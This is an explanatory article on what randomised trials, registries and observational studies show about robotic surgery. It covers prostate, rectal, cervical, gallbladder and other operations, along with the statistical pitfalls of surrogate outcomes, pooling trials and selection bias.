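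This second difference was statistically significant, but Coughlin and colleagues advised caution because doctors had not followed a standard plan for the men's care after surgery, and some men had received further cancer treatment. Scans showed no significant difference in progression. After the 12-week results, Yaxley and colleagues had encouraged patients to look for "an experienced surgeon they trust" rather than a particular method.

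Robotic surgery did better in a later trial in São Paulo. *Perioperative, Oncological, and Functional Outcomes* (Nahas and colleagues, 2024) reports on 342 men randomly assigned to robotic or open surgery. The main outcome was complications within 90 days, which affected 11.1 per cent of the robotic group and 17.3 per cent of the open group. This difference was not significant (p = 0.107). The robotic group lost less blood, a median of 250 millilitres against 720, and left hospital sooner.

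The differences in continence and sexual function were larger. Three months after surgery, 80.5 per cent of the robotic group and 64.7 per cent of the open group were continent. At 18 months the figures were 95.4 and 78.8 per cent, which, if accurate, means one extra man is continent for every six who have the robotic operation instead of the open one. At six months, 30.6 per cent of the robotic group had recovered potency, against 6.9 per cent of the open group, and the robotic group's sexual function scores remained higher up to a year after surgery. Overall quality of life and cancer control did not differ significantly.

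A patient who could expect those results would have good reason to want the robot, but they are less secure than they look. In *Minimally invasive radical prostatectomy versus open radical prostatectomy*, Matalani, Costa and colleagues (2025) note that the nurse who collected the data knew which operation each man had received. The São Paulo team also counted a man as continent if he used up to one pad a day, while the Brisbane team required no pads.

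Dropouts may also have affected both trials. The São Paulo researchers assigned men to the two operations in equal proportions, but 171 had robotic surgery and only 156 had open surgery. Most or all of the 15 who left had therefore probably been assigned to open surgery. In Brisbane, 12 of the 18 men who withdrew came from the open-surgery group. Some of these men had perhaps hoped for the robot. Others who were disappointed may have stayed and judged their recovery more harshly.

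Neither trial can separate the effect of the robot from that of the smaller incisions. LAP-01 is more useful for that because it compared robotic with laparoscopic prostatectomy. *Comparative evaluation of continence and potency after radical prostatectomy* reports that continence was better with the robot at three months, but that there was no significant difference at six or twelve. The robot itself therefore seems to help some men regain continence sooner.

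### Rectal cancer

Surgery for rectal cancer removes the diseased part of the bowel and the fatty tissue around it, which may contain cancer cells. The surgeon works deep in the pelvis, close to the nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. Laparoscopy was already an established method for this operation, so the trials compared robotic surgery with it.

The main outcome in ROLARR, the first large international trial, was conversion, which is when a surgeon cannot safely finish a keyhole operation and has to make a large incision instead. *Essential Updates 2024–2026* explains that surgeons regarded conversion as the most direct measure of whether the robot's jointed instruments and steady view could overcome the limits of straight laparoscopic tools. Conversion also matters to patients, who wake up with a large wound after expecting a few small ones.

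ROLARR included 471 patients at 29 sites in 10 countries. *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* describes how the researchers balanced the two groups within each surgeon's patients, so that every surgeon had to perform both operations. This kept the best surgeons from all ending up in one group, but it could not ensure that each surgeon was equally good at both operations.

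In ROLARR, surgeons converted 8.1 per cent of the robotic operations and 12.2 per cent of the laparoscopic ones to open surgery. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.21. The best estimate is therefore that the robot reduced the odds of conversion (converted operations divided by unconverted ones) by 39 per cent, but the data also fit anything from a 69 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase. The trial did not establish whether the robot reduced conversions.

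The other results gave hospitals little reason to prefer the robot. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* reports similar complication rates, an identical 30-day death rate of 0.9 per cent, and no significant difference in bladder or sexual function after six months. Robotic surgery cost about $1,100 more per patient, mainly because of instruments and time in the operating room. In the table of trials in *Current Evidence in Robotic Colorectal Surgery*, robotic operations took 37.5 minutes longer on average, with an interval from 22 to 53 minutes.

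REAL, a trial at 11 experienced Chinese hospitals, was more than twice as large. It included only patients with cancer in the middle or lower rectum, where laparoscopy is hardest, and its surgeons had to complete their learning curve before it began. Researchers randomly assigned 1,240 patients and analysed 1,171. The main outcome was whether the cancer came back within three years in or near the place where the surgeon had removed it (locoregional recurrence).

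The researchers published the long-term results in *JAMA* in 2025. The European Society of Coloproctology, a surgeons' association, gives the main figures in *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026). Local recurrence was 1.6 per cent after robotic surgery (interval 0.6 to 2.6) and 4.0 per cent after laparoscopy (interval 2.4 to 5.6). At those rates, using the robot instead of a laparoscope would prevent one local recurrence for about every 42 patients.

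ESCP also reports better urinary, sexual and bowel function in the robotic group at three and six months. At twelve months, urinary function was still better, as was sexual function in men. These results fit surgeons' long-standing argument that a steadier instrument and a better view should help them avoid the pelvic nerves.

The benefit to survival was less certain. After three years, 87.2 per cent of the robotic group and 83.4 per cent of the laparoscopic group were alive without a recurrence. The hazard ratio was 0.74 (confidence interval 0.56 to 0.98), so at any given time patients in the robotic group were about 26 per cent less likely to relapse or die. Overall survival was 94.7 per cent in the robotic group and 93.0 per cent in the laparoscopic group, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.16).

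REAL is the best randomised evidence that a surgical robot can improve cancer control. It merits serious attention because researchers designed it to detect a difference in local recurrence, and because the pathologists did not know which operation each patient had had (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, 2026).

But the main result depends on few recurrences. The published rates imply only about nine in the robotic group and 23 in the laparoscopic group, and 69 of the patients who entered the trial were missing from the analysis. The conclusion would probably hold unless those patients fared very differently from the rest, but a difference of about 14 recurrences is small enough to leave some doubt. Silva-Vaz and colleagues also warn that all the hospitals were busy Chinese centres. They recommend the robot for middle and low rectal cancer where surgeons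 are expert with it, and expert laparoscopy elsewhere.

Conversion fell from 3.9 to 1.7 per cent in REAL, according to *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer*. This is a larger relative reduction than in ROLARR, but the trials don't contradict each other, because ROLARR's confidence interval easily includes a reduction of that size. The review suggests that REAL detected the reduction because the trial was larger and concentrated on low tumours.

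A smaller Korean trial, COLRAR, found less support for robotic surgery. Its researchers randomly assigned 295 patients to robotic or laparoscopic surgery, then stopped early because patients were joining too slowly. They found no significant improvement with the robot in how completely surgeons removed the tissue around the rectum. Among patients who had treatment before surgery, the edge of the removed tissue was free of cancer in all of the robotic group and 93.9 per cent of the laparoscopic group.

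Song and colleagues published the five-year results in the *British Journal of Surgery*. According to a surgical newsletter's summary, STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026), about 92 per cent of patients were alive five years after either operation, and survival without relapse was also similar. With groups of about 150 patients, the margin of error on a difference in survival is roughly six percentage points either way, so the Korean result is compatible with equal survival but also with a difference like the 1.7 points in REAL. STITCHES adds that the analysis hinting at better local control after chemoradiotherapy was unplanned, so another trial needs to confirm it.

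Robotic rectal surgery may be worth its higher price if patients benefit enough. In Spain, the ROBOCOSTES study found that a robotic operation cost about €920 more than a laparoscopic one, but patients gained more quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with health. Silva-Vaz and colleagues report that the study's researchers considered the robot good value in the Spanish health system. A hospital that does fewer of these operations might reach a different conclusion.

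### Bladder, pancreas and hernia

Two trials compared robot-assisted and open surgery to remove the bladder in patients with cancer. In the American trial, RAZOR, robotic surgery was no worse than open surgery at keeping the cancer from progressing over two years. The British trial, iROC, recruited quickly after a London hospital stopped offering the fully robotic operation outside the trial. Its robotic surgery patients spent about two more of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital than its open surgery patients. This measure includes readmissions and deaths as well as the first stay, so it is a better measure of recovery than the date a patient first goes home.

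Pancreatic surgery is a harder test. In a pancreatoduodenectomy, the surgeon removes the head of the pancreas and part of the small intestine, then reconnects what is left. Serious complications are common whatever the method. In a 2026 analysis in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Menso and colleagues pooled four randomised trials comparing robotic with open surgery. The trials included 745 patients at 25 busy hospitals in seven countries.

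STITCHES's *Robotic pancreatoduodenectomy is as safe as open surgery and speeds recovery* (2026) gives major complication rates of 34 per cent with the robot and 32 per cent with open surgery. Patients recovered normal function about two days sooner with the robot. If the groups were about equal in size, the data are consistent with anything from about five percentage points fewer major complications with the robot to nine points more. So the analysis gives reasonable reassurance about safety but does not establish that the risks are the same. Three of the four trials also raised concerns about bias, and none of the results apply to hospitals that rarely do the operation.

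In Michigan, robot use had grown most in hernia repair, which surgeons could already do laparoscopically. RIVAL, a small American trial of groin hernia repair, found no clear difference in complications or pain over the first 30 days, but the robotic repairs took longer and cost more. A more recent trial, ROLAIS, compared 74 robotic and 65 laparoscopic repairs. *Systemic inflammatory response after robotic versus laparoscopic abdominal surgery* reports lower C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, one and three days after robotic surgery. A second marker was also lower.

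These markers are surrogate measures. Less inflammation might mean less pain or a faster return to work, but any benefit would have to be large enough to justify the extra time and cost.

### Counting trials and pooling them

Someone who wants an overall verdict can count how many trials found a significant benefit, or combine the data from all the trials in a meta-analysis. The two approaches can give different answers from the same trials.

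The University of Texas team's review of 50 trials, *The Evidence Behind Robot-Assisted Abdominopelvic Surgery* (2021), used the first approach. Of the 39 trials that reported complications on a standard scale of severity, 4 found fewer with the robot. Most trials also showed no difference in conversion or long-term results. The reviewers concluded that existing robots had no clear advantage and were costly, though later versions might do better.

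Four out of 39 is about what we would expect if the robot had a modest benefit, because the trials were small, with an average of 98 patients. If the robot reduced complications from 20 to 14 per cent, a trial with 49 patients in each group would find a significant difference only about one time in eight, because chance can easily hide a difference of three patients. Among 39 trials of that size, about five would find a significant difference, compared with about one favouring the robot by luck if it made no difference.

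The actual count of four is therefore close to what we would expect from trials of this size if the robot were useful. We could also see that count if the robot helped with a few operations and made no difference to the rest. The reviewers acknowledged that several trials may have been too small to detect differences that matter. They did not pool the results because the trials differed too much, both within and between surgical specialties.

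A meta-analysis avoids the problem of small trials by using the size of each difference, not only whether it was significant. Researchers compare the two groups within each trial, then average the results, giving more weight to the trials that provide more information. Several small differences in the same direction can together be convincing, even if chance could explain each one alone.

Complications were less common with the robot in both the Brisbane and São Paulo prostate trials, but neither difference was significant, so counting significant results would show no benefit from the robot in either trial. Matalani and colleagues pooled these trials with an Italian comparison of laparoscopic and open prostatectomy and found that the odds of a complication were about half as high after keyhole surgery as after open surgery (odds ratio 0.465, interval 0.30 to 0.72).

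The Italian trial tested laparoscopic surgery without a robot, so it provides no evidence about the robot itself. Combining the complications reported in only the two robotic trials in the same way gives an odds ratio of about 0.53, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.90, so the benefit is still significant. This is reasonable evidence that robotic prostatectomy causes fewer complications than open prostatectomy, although it comes from just two hospitals.

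Conversion in rectal surgery shows the same effect across more trials. *Current Evidence in Robotic Colorectal Surgery* lists eight randomised comparisons with laparoscopy. Conversion was less common with the robot in six, but significantly so in only two, REAL and a trial of 51 patients. Silva-Vaz and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 15 trials which found that robotic surgery reduced the risk of conversion by 47 per cent, with an interval from 26 to 62 per cent.

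ROLARR's inconclusive result fits this pattern, and the robot now seems likely to reduce conversions to open surgery. The same meta-analysis found no significant difference in leaks where the surgeon had rejoined the bowel, in wound infections or in urinary retention. The evidence that the robot reduces conversions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces complications after rectal surgery.

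Pooling trials can also hide a finding. Researchers in São Paulo found much better continence with the robot, while those in Brisbane found similar urinary function with and without it. When Matalani and colleagues combined the results for continence at six months, they got an odds ratio of 1.44 in the robot's favour, with a confidence interval from 0.44 to 4.73. They reported no significant difference, but the interval is wide mainly because the trials disagreed. The average of two conflicting results is a poor guide to what a patient should expect at either hospital, and adding more patients will not help much until researchers understand why the results differ.

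In the same pooled analysis, keyhole surgery left cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue somewhat more often than open surgery (odds ratio 1.40, interval 0.99 to 1.99). Accepting the pooled evidence that the robot reduces complications means taking this possible drawback seriously too. However, it is a surrogate measure, and neither robotic trial found that cancer progressed more often after robotic surgery.

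Meta-analysis cannot correct flaws in the trials it pools. If patients report better recovery because they know they had robotic surgery and expected it to help, pooling ten such trials gives a precise but biased estimate of the robot's effect. Agreement among several meta-analyses is also weaker evidence than it seems if they use the same data. Muafa and Balkam (2026), in *Robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic surgery for colorectal resection in oncologic surgery*, note that earlier meta-analyses of colorectal surgery included overlapping trials. A large trial such as REAL will appear in most new meta-analyses.

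For these reasons, judging the robot for each operation against a particular alternative is more useful than giving a single overall verdict. None of the trials described here found that using the robot clearly harmed patients, unlike the cervical cancer trial, in which women did worse after keyhole surgery than after open surgery. The table gives the results for each operation.

| Operation | Compared with | Better with the robot | No clear difference | Worse or unknown |
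|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate removal | Open surgery | Blood loss, hospital stay, probably complications | Cancer progression | Effect on continence and sexual function uncertain, because trials disagree |
| Prostate removal | Laparoscopy | Continence at 3 months | Continence at 6 and 12 months | Long-term cancer control unknown |
| Middle and low rectal cancer surgery | Laparoscopy | Conversion; local recurrence and early function in one large trial | Overall survival | Longer and more expensive in ROLARR; cancer benefit outside expert centres unknown |
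| Bladder removal | Open surgery | Slightly more time out of hospital | Cancer progression over two years | Very long-term results unknown |
| Pancreatoduodenectomy | Open surgery | Recovery about two days sooner | Major complications | Results in less busy hospitals unknown |
| Groin hernia repair | Laparoscopy | Blood markers of inflammation | Early complications and pain | Longer and more expensive in RIVAL |

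## Can an operation go better while the patient does no better, or worse?

In a randomised trial of surgery for early cervical cancer, women who had keyhole surgery went home two days sooner than women who had open surgery, but more of the keyhole group died. Surgeons had been offering the keyhole operation for more than a decade when the results came out in 2018. Most of the earlier evidence was about the operation itself and the first weeks of recovery.

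### What surgeons believed about cervical cancer

The standard operation for early cervical cancer is a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb, the cervix, the top of the vagina and the tissue around them. American and European guidelines accepted either open or keyhole surgery. Before the trial, surgeons did nearly 75 per cent of these operations by keyhole surgery, according to Houston Methodist's *Pivotal Cervical Cancer Study Finds Open Surgery Superior to Minimally Invasive Techniques*. A cancer surgeon interviewed in The Cancer Letter's *SGO’s Kesterson* (2018) recalled that early data had shown less blood loss, fewer complications, shorter hospital stays and a quicker return to normal activity with keyhole surgery than with open surgery.

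There was also some weak evidence about survival. *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer* (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 1,539 patients that found no significant difference in deaths between laparoscopic and open surgery. Only two of the studies had data on overall survival, and the confidence interval ran from a 52 per cent lower risk of death with laparoscopy to a 71 per cent higher one. In another study, the cancer returned in about 10 per cent of women after either robotic or open surgery. But 11 per cent of the women in the open group had bulky tumours, compared with 4 per cent in the robotic group, so the robotic group should have done better.

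Surgeons also had evidence from endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. Studies had found fewer complications after laparoscopy and equivalent cancer results five years later, so it was reasonable to expect the same for cervical cancer.

### The LACC trial

The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial began recruiting in 2008 and included 33 hospitals worldwide. The researchers planned to randomly assign 740 women to keyhole or open surgery. They hoped to show that keyhole surgery was non-inferior, which they defined as no more than 7.2 percentage points worse at keeping women free of cancer for four and a half years. Each hospital first had to submit results from at least ten keyhole radical hysterectomies and two unedited videos.

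In June 2017 the trial's independent safety committee noticed more deaths in the keyhole group and recommended a pause. Further follow-up confirmed the imbalance, and the trial closed to new patients that November, with 631 women enrolled.

| Result in LACC (first analysis, 2018) | Keyhole surgery | Open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital stay | 3 days | 5 days |
| Complications during surgery | 11.4% | 10.5% |
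| Complications in the first six weeks | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Alive after 3 years | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Free of cancer after 4.5 years | 86.0% | 96.5% |

Someone who saw only the first three rows would probably choose keyhole surgery. The gap in the last row is 10.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4.7 to 16.4. The cancer had returned in 27 women after keyhole surgery and in 7 after open surgery.

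The first analysis probably exaggerated the effect on deaths. It estimated that women were six times as likely to die after keyhole surgery as after open surgery, but it was based on only 22 deaths. Salehi and Falconer (2025), in *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard*, report that the ratio fell to 2.71 (interval 1.32 to 5.59) with complete follow-up and 38 deaths. Houston Methodist gives final survival as 90.6 per cent after keyhole surgery and 96.2 per cent after open surgery, or about one extra death for every 18 women who had keyhole surgery.

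Observational studies published around the same time had similar results. *Survival after minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for early-stage cervical cancer* (Melamed, Margul and colleagues, 2018) used American cancer registries. Four-year mortality was 9.1 per cent after keyhole surgery and 5.3 per cent after open surgery, according to MD Anderson's *Minimally invasive surgery associated with worse survival for women with cervical cancer* (2018). A team at the University of Toronto also found more deaths and recurrences after keyhole surgery, and The Cancer Letter (2019) reports that the harm may not have depended on the surgeon's experience.

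Salehi and Falconer, who lead a newer trial, accept that LACC sets the current standard of care, but they think 48 recurrences are too few to justify abandoning a technique for good. They also note that the 34 recurrences in the first analysis came from only 14 of the 33 hospitals, which might mean that a few hospitals were doing the keyhole operation badly. But if those recurrences were spread at random across 33 hospitals of equal size, we would expect only about 21 hospitals to have any, and fewer if some hospitals treated many more women than others. The clustering is therefore weak evidence against the trial's result.

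Some surgeons still report good results with keyhole surgery. *Long-Term Oncological Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Open Radical Surgery* reports five-year survival at one hospital of 95.8 per cent after laparoscopy and 95.5 per cent after open surgery. The hospital may have an unusually safe technique, but the study was observational, like those that had reassured surgeons before LACC. Most surgeons seem to have trusted the LACC trial. *Controversies and Advances in the Personalized Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* cites a study of several hospitals in which the keyhole share of these operations fell from 65 to 30 per cent.

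### Was the robot to blame?

LACC compared keyhole surgery with open surgery. Surgeons chose which keyhole method to use, and they used a robot in 15.6 per cent of keyhole cases (45 women). In that small group, cancer-free survival was 10.4 percentage points lower than after open surgery, almost the same gap as for laparoscopy, but the confidence interval ran from 24.7 points lower to 3.9 points higher. The trial provides no evidence that using a robot avoids the problem or adds to it.

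The US regulator, the FDA (2019), responded with a warning about robots in particular. In a notice of 28 February, it told patients and doctors that no one had established whether patients survive longer after robotic cancer surgery than after traditional surgery. The notice covered all cancer operations, including mastectomy, the removal of a breast. It cited "one limited report" of possibly lower long-term survival after robotic hysterectomy for cervical cancer.

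Intuitive correctly replied that LACC included too few robotic patients for a meaningful result. The company acknowledged that the registry study included enough, and called for more research into the cause. It also pointed to more than 18,000 scientific articles about the da Vinci, but we can't infer much about survival from that number unless we know how many of the articles followed patients for years.

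### Fewer complications during surgery, but not afterwards

RACC, a European trial partly funded by the Intuitive Foundation, tests the robot more directly. Its researchers randomly assigned 900 women with early cervical cancer to robotic or open surgery and published their first results in *JAMA Surgery* in October 2026.

Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026) reports complications during surgery in 5.7 per cent of the robotic group and 10.0 per cent of the open group. Most of the difference came from less serious complications. Within 30 days, 33.4 per cent of the robotic group and 34.8 per cent of the open group had a complication. Rates of serious complications, repeat operations and readmissions were also similar. After a month, physical function and pain differed slightly between the groups, but overall recovery was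 about the same.

The smoother operation therefore had no clear benefit afterwards, although the trial could have missed a modest one. If the groups were equal in size, the 30-day results are consistent with anything from about eight percentage points fewer complications with the robot to five points more. That range includes a reduction as large as the one during surgery.

These results do not show whether robotic surgery is safe for women with cervical cancer. RACC's main outcome is survival without a recurrence, and researchers were still following the women to measure it as of the trial's October report. An American trial, ROCC, is also comparing robotic with open surgery. GOG Foundation's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer* lists a target of 840 women and a completion date of August 2028. If they go to plan, RACC, ROCC and a Chinese trial of keyhole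 surgery should together record about 550 recurrences and deaths, more than ten times as many as LACC did.

### Why the early measures missed the harm

Blood loss, complications and length of stay mostly reflect how much damage the operation does to the patient. Keyhole surgery can improve these outcomes by making smaller wounds. But cancer recurrence depends on whether living cancer cells are left behind. If a new method doesn't affect that, as seems true of laparoscopy for endometrial cancer, patients can reasonably choose based on recovery.

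Cervical tumours are more exposed than endometrial tumours, which usually sit inside the womb. A cervical tumour often grows on the surface of the cervix, and the surgeon has to cut close to it to separate the cervix from the vagina. In keyhole surgery the surgeon also inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide, often moves the womb with an instrument called a uterine manipulator, and pulls the cervix out through the vagina. Any of these steps might spread cancer cells without causing more bleeding or a longer hospital stay.

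A little evidence supports this explanation. Ramirez and colleagues describe a study of 128 women who had keyhole surgery. The cancer returned in 16 per cent of those whose surgeons made the cut around the cervix from inside the gas-filled abdomen, and in 5 per cent of those whose surgeons made it through the vagina. At those rates, the cancer returned in only about a dozen women, and Salehi and Falconer regard the proposed causes as mainly theoretical. RACC and ROCC do not allow the uterine manipulator, so if robotic surgery does well in them, surgeons may have learned how to do the keyhole operation safely. That result would not show that LACC's finding was wrong for the operation as surgeons did it then.

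A surrogate measure can therefore mislead when the new method affects the outcome in a way the surrogate does not capture. The keyhole operation did harm by some means other than blood loss, so measuring blood loss more accurately would not have revealed the harm.

Researchers can also choose the right outcome and still learn nothing about it for years. LACC's safety committee raised the alarm nine years after the first woman joined, partly because recruitment was slow. If the trial had followed patients for only 30 days, the period the FDA relied on for its clearances, the keyhole operation would have looked like a modest success.

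Surrogate measures can also make a new method look worse than it is. In the Brisbane prostate trial, the tissue sample results were worse for the robot, but the later blood test results were better. A hospital that rejected the robot because of the tissue samples might therefore have made a mistake, though neither result was secure.

### A rare injury hidden in the complication rate

A serious harm can go unnoticed in an overall complication rate if it is rare. In gallbladder surgery, surgeons most want to avoid injuring the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. A patient with a severe injury may need an operation to reconnect the liver and intestine, and between 4 and 6.5 per cent of patients die within 30 days of this operation.

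In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023), Kalata, Thumma and colleagues studied about a million Medicare patients who had their gallbladders removed between 2010 and 2019, some 25,000 of them with a robot. After adjustment for recorded differences, 20.5 per cent of patients had a complication after robotic surgery and 20.6 per cent after laparoscopic surgery. But 0.7 per cent of patients in the robotic group had a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair, compared with 0.2 per cent in the laparoscopic group. That is about one extra injury for every 200 operations, too few for most surgeons to notice in their own practice.

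Surgeons may have used the robot for harder cases. To check, Kalata and colleagues used regional differences in how common robotic gallbladder surgery was. A patient's region affects her chance of having a robotic operation but should have little to do with how difficult her gallbladder is to remove. This method reduced the gap to 0.4 against 0.2 per cent, or one extra injury for every 500 operations. Selection bias therefore probably explained part of the original difference, but the remaining difference was still statistically significant.

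The surgeon Dickens (2024), in *Common Bile Duct Injury in Cholecystectomy*, accepted that research based on insurance claims can be informative but stressed the many limitations of claims, including that they do not show how inflamed a gallbladder was. Several of the same researchers then divided Medicare patients into three groups by their risk of a poor result. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) reports about three times as many bile duct injuries with the robot as with laparoscopy in every group. The injuries were more common in low-risk patients who had robotic surgery (0.47 per cent) than in high-risk patients who had laparoscopy (0.33 per cent).

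This makes it less likely that sicker patients explain the difference, but the support is weaker than it looks because the ratios for the three groups (3.14, 3.13 and 3.11) and their confidence intervals are almost identical. Separate groups of patients would normally differ more, so the figures may come from a statistical model that assumes the robot has the same relative effect on everyone.

Other data do not show the extra injuries. Danford (2025), in *Study*, describes an analysis of more than 844,000 urgent gallbladder removals between 2016 and 2021, in which bile duct injuries were about equally common with both methods, though robotic patients had more complications after surgery and longer stays. The review *Robotic Cholecystectomy* cites experienced surgeons whose rate of major bile duct injury with the robot was between 0 and 0.1 per cent. It also reports that the odds of converting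 to open surgery were about half as high with the robot. Avoiding conversion spares the patient a large wound, but a low conversion rate does not show that the bile duct is safe.

Surgeons' inexperience with the robot may explain much of the disagreement. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* reports that 87 per cent of the surgeons in Medicare data who used the robot to remove gallbladders did so fewer than ten times, and estimates that a surgeon needs 300 to 450 robotic cases to match the injury rate of laparoscopy. Laparoscopy also caused more bile duct injuries than open surgery when it was new, then became safer with training and experience, and robotic surgery may well do the same. But the extra risk of early laparoscopy came with smaller wounds than open surgery, a benefit that robotic surgery doesn't offer over laparoscopy.

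### What injury reports leave out

The FDA also collects reports of harm after a device goes on sale, in a public database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report suspected device-related events, while doctors and patients may choose to. A report describes what happened and usually indicates whether it involved a malfunction, an injury or a death.

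These reports are useful for detecting mechanical faults. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons did an estimated 1.75 million robotic operations. About three quarters concerned malfunctions, such as burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient, electrical arcing, and instruments moving when the surgeon did not intend them to. There were 1,391 reports of injuries and 144 of deaths. A manufacturer can use such reports to find and fix a faulty part without waiting for a clinical trial.

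The database's reports are much less useful for working out how often robotic surgery harms patients. From 2007 onwards, it received about 83 reports of injury or death of any kind per 100,000 robotic operations. Kalata and colleagues' lower estimate implies about 400 severe bile duct injuries per 100,000 robotic gallbladder removals, which is nearly five times that rate for this one injury. The two figures cover different years and patients, and many bile duct injuries would have happened without a robot. But a hospital may see no reason to report the device if a surgeon cuts the wrong duct with an instrument that is working perfectly.

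Some surgical errors reach the database. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 and classed 2,084 as involving harm, including one in which a patient died after the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery. The reports have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the same patients would have done better with another method.

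Cancer that returns two years after an operation is even less likely to lead to a report, because it looks like the result of the disease rather than a fault in the machine. When the FDA issued its warning in 2019, it had received only a "small number" of reports of injuries from robotic cancer operations. The evidence of worse survival in cervical cancer came from researchers who followed women for years and compared their survival with that of women who had open surgery.

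## Why do studies of the same robot disagree?

In English hospital records, men did much better after robotic prostatectomy than after other methods, while the Brisbane trial found little difference from open surgery. For gallbladder removal, some researchers find more bile duct injuries with the robot than with laparoscopy, and others find fewer. Some of these disagreements come from bias, so at least one result is wrong. In others, both results may be right, because the robot helps some surgeons and patients more than others or improves on one older method but not another.

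### How a useless robot can look good

Suppose a robot has no effect on the risk of complications, which is 5 per cent for low-risk patients and 20 per cent for high-risk patients. Surgeons tend to use the robot on healthier people, so 80 per cent of the robot patients are low-risk, compared with half of the open-surgery patients.

Suppose 5 per cent of low-risk patients and 20 per cent of high-risk patients have complications, whether the surgery is robotic or open. If 100 robot patients include 80 at low risk and 20 at high risk, each group has 4 complications on average, for a total rate of 8 per cent. If 100 open-surgery patients are split evenly, the low-risk half has 2.5 on average and the high-risk half has 10, for a total rate of 12.5 per cent. The robot's rate is more than a third lower only because more of its patients were at low risk.

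Even with a million patients, a study with the same mix would still produce rates of 8 and 12.5 per cent, only with a narrower confidence interval. Comparing low-risk patients with each other, and high-risk patients with each other, would remove the false gap, but only if someone had recorded who was at high risk. If the records identified just half of the high-risk patients, and the robot and comparison groups were the same size, adjusting for risk would reduce the false gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 2.75. A reader might then mistake the remaining 2.75 points for the robot's real effect.

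If surgeons instead save the robot for difficult cases, the bias reverses, and a robot that has no effect on outcomes looks harmful.

### Healthier men in England and Victoria

Ashtari Tafti reports that 8 per cent of the English men who had robotic prostatectomies had an adverse event, compared with 19 per cent of those who had surgery without a robot. The robotic patients stayed in hospital for 1.9 days, compared with 4 days for the others. But they were also younger and healthier, so the raw figures don't show how much of the difference, if any, was due to the robot.

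*Comparison of urinary and sexual patient-reported outcomes* (Rechtman, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) used an Australian registry to study 3,826 men in Victoria who answered a questionnaire about a year after surgery. The robot patients differed from the open-surgery patients, so a fair comparison of their outcomes has to compare similar men. Of the robot patients, 85 per cent had surgery in a private hospital, against 61 per cent of the open-surgery patients. They were also more likely to live in a wealthy area and less likely to have high-risk cancer.

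The researchers used propensity score matching to make the groups more alike. They estimated each man's chance of having the robotic operation from his age, PSA level, cancer risk, neighbourhood and hospital, the year, and his surgeon's years as a specialist. Then they paired men who had different operations but about the same estimated chance.

| Result one year after surgery | Robot compared with open, before matching | After matching |
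|---|---|---|
| Moderate or big urinary problem | 1.7 percentage points fewer men | 0.5 points more |
| At least one pad a day | 3.4 points fewer | 0.8 points fewer |
| Continence score (0 to 100) | 1.3 higher | 0.8 lower |
| Score for irritation and obstruction (0 to 100) | 1.0 higher | 1.0 higher |
| Moderate or big sexual problem | 0.3 points fewer | 0.9 points fewer |
| Sexual function score (0 to 100) | 6.7 higher | 3.7 higher |

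Four of the six differences shrank after matching. Three of those were small enough to be due to chance even before matching, so their shrinking is weak evidence of selection bias. The fourth, in the sexual function score, is better evidence because the difference was large and matching removed almost half of it.

The remaining difference was still statistically significant, though Rechtman and colleagues judged a difference of less than four points too small to matter to patients. The difference may also be partly due to bias, since the matching did not account for the men's sexual function before surgery. For continence, the confidence interval ran from 3.3 points worse with the robot to 1.6 points better, so a large average benefit in ordinary Victorian hospitals is unlikely.

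### Using distance as a lottery

Matching accounts only for recorded differences between patients. Ashtari Tafti tried to account for unrecorded differences too, by using where patients lived. The result is the strongest evidence that robotic prostatectomy helped patients in ordinary practice.

English hospitals decided for themselves whether to buy a robot, and they bought them at different times. A man having a prostate operation had about a 60 per cent chance of robotic surgery if his nearest hospital had a robot. Every extra ten kilometres he had to travel to reach one reduced that chance by about six percentage points, and for men who had to travel more than 100 extra kilometres it was about 10 per cent. People rarely choose where to live based on access to prostate surgery, so distance worked somewhat like random assignment.

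Suppose 60 per cent of men who live near a robot have the robotic operation, compared with 10 per cent of men who live far away, and adverse events are five percentage points less common among those who live near. Then out of every 100 men who live near a robot, 50 have the robotic operation only because of where they live, and there are five fewer adverse events than among 100 men who live far away. If the robot causes the whole difference, it prevents five events in 50 operations, or ten per 100. The calculation includes everyone in each area, whichever operation they had, so surgeons' choice of healthier men for the robot doesn't bias the result.

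Economists call this an instrumental variable. Ashtari Tafti used a version that also allows the robot's effect to vary between surgeons and patients. The study compared men from the same postal area at different times, as the average extra distance to a robot fell from 61 kilometres in 2007 to 7 in 2017.

By this method, the robot reduced adverse events by about ten percentage points and hospital stays by about 45 per cent. The adverse events included deaths, emergency readmissions, blood transfusions, urinary complications, and erectile dysfunction that needed further surgery. The ten-point estimate is close to the raw gap of 11 points. If it is right, selection bias explains little of the gap in England, even though the robot patients were clearly healthier.

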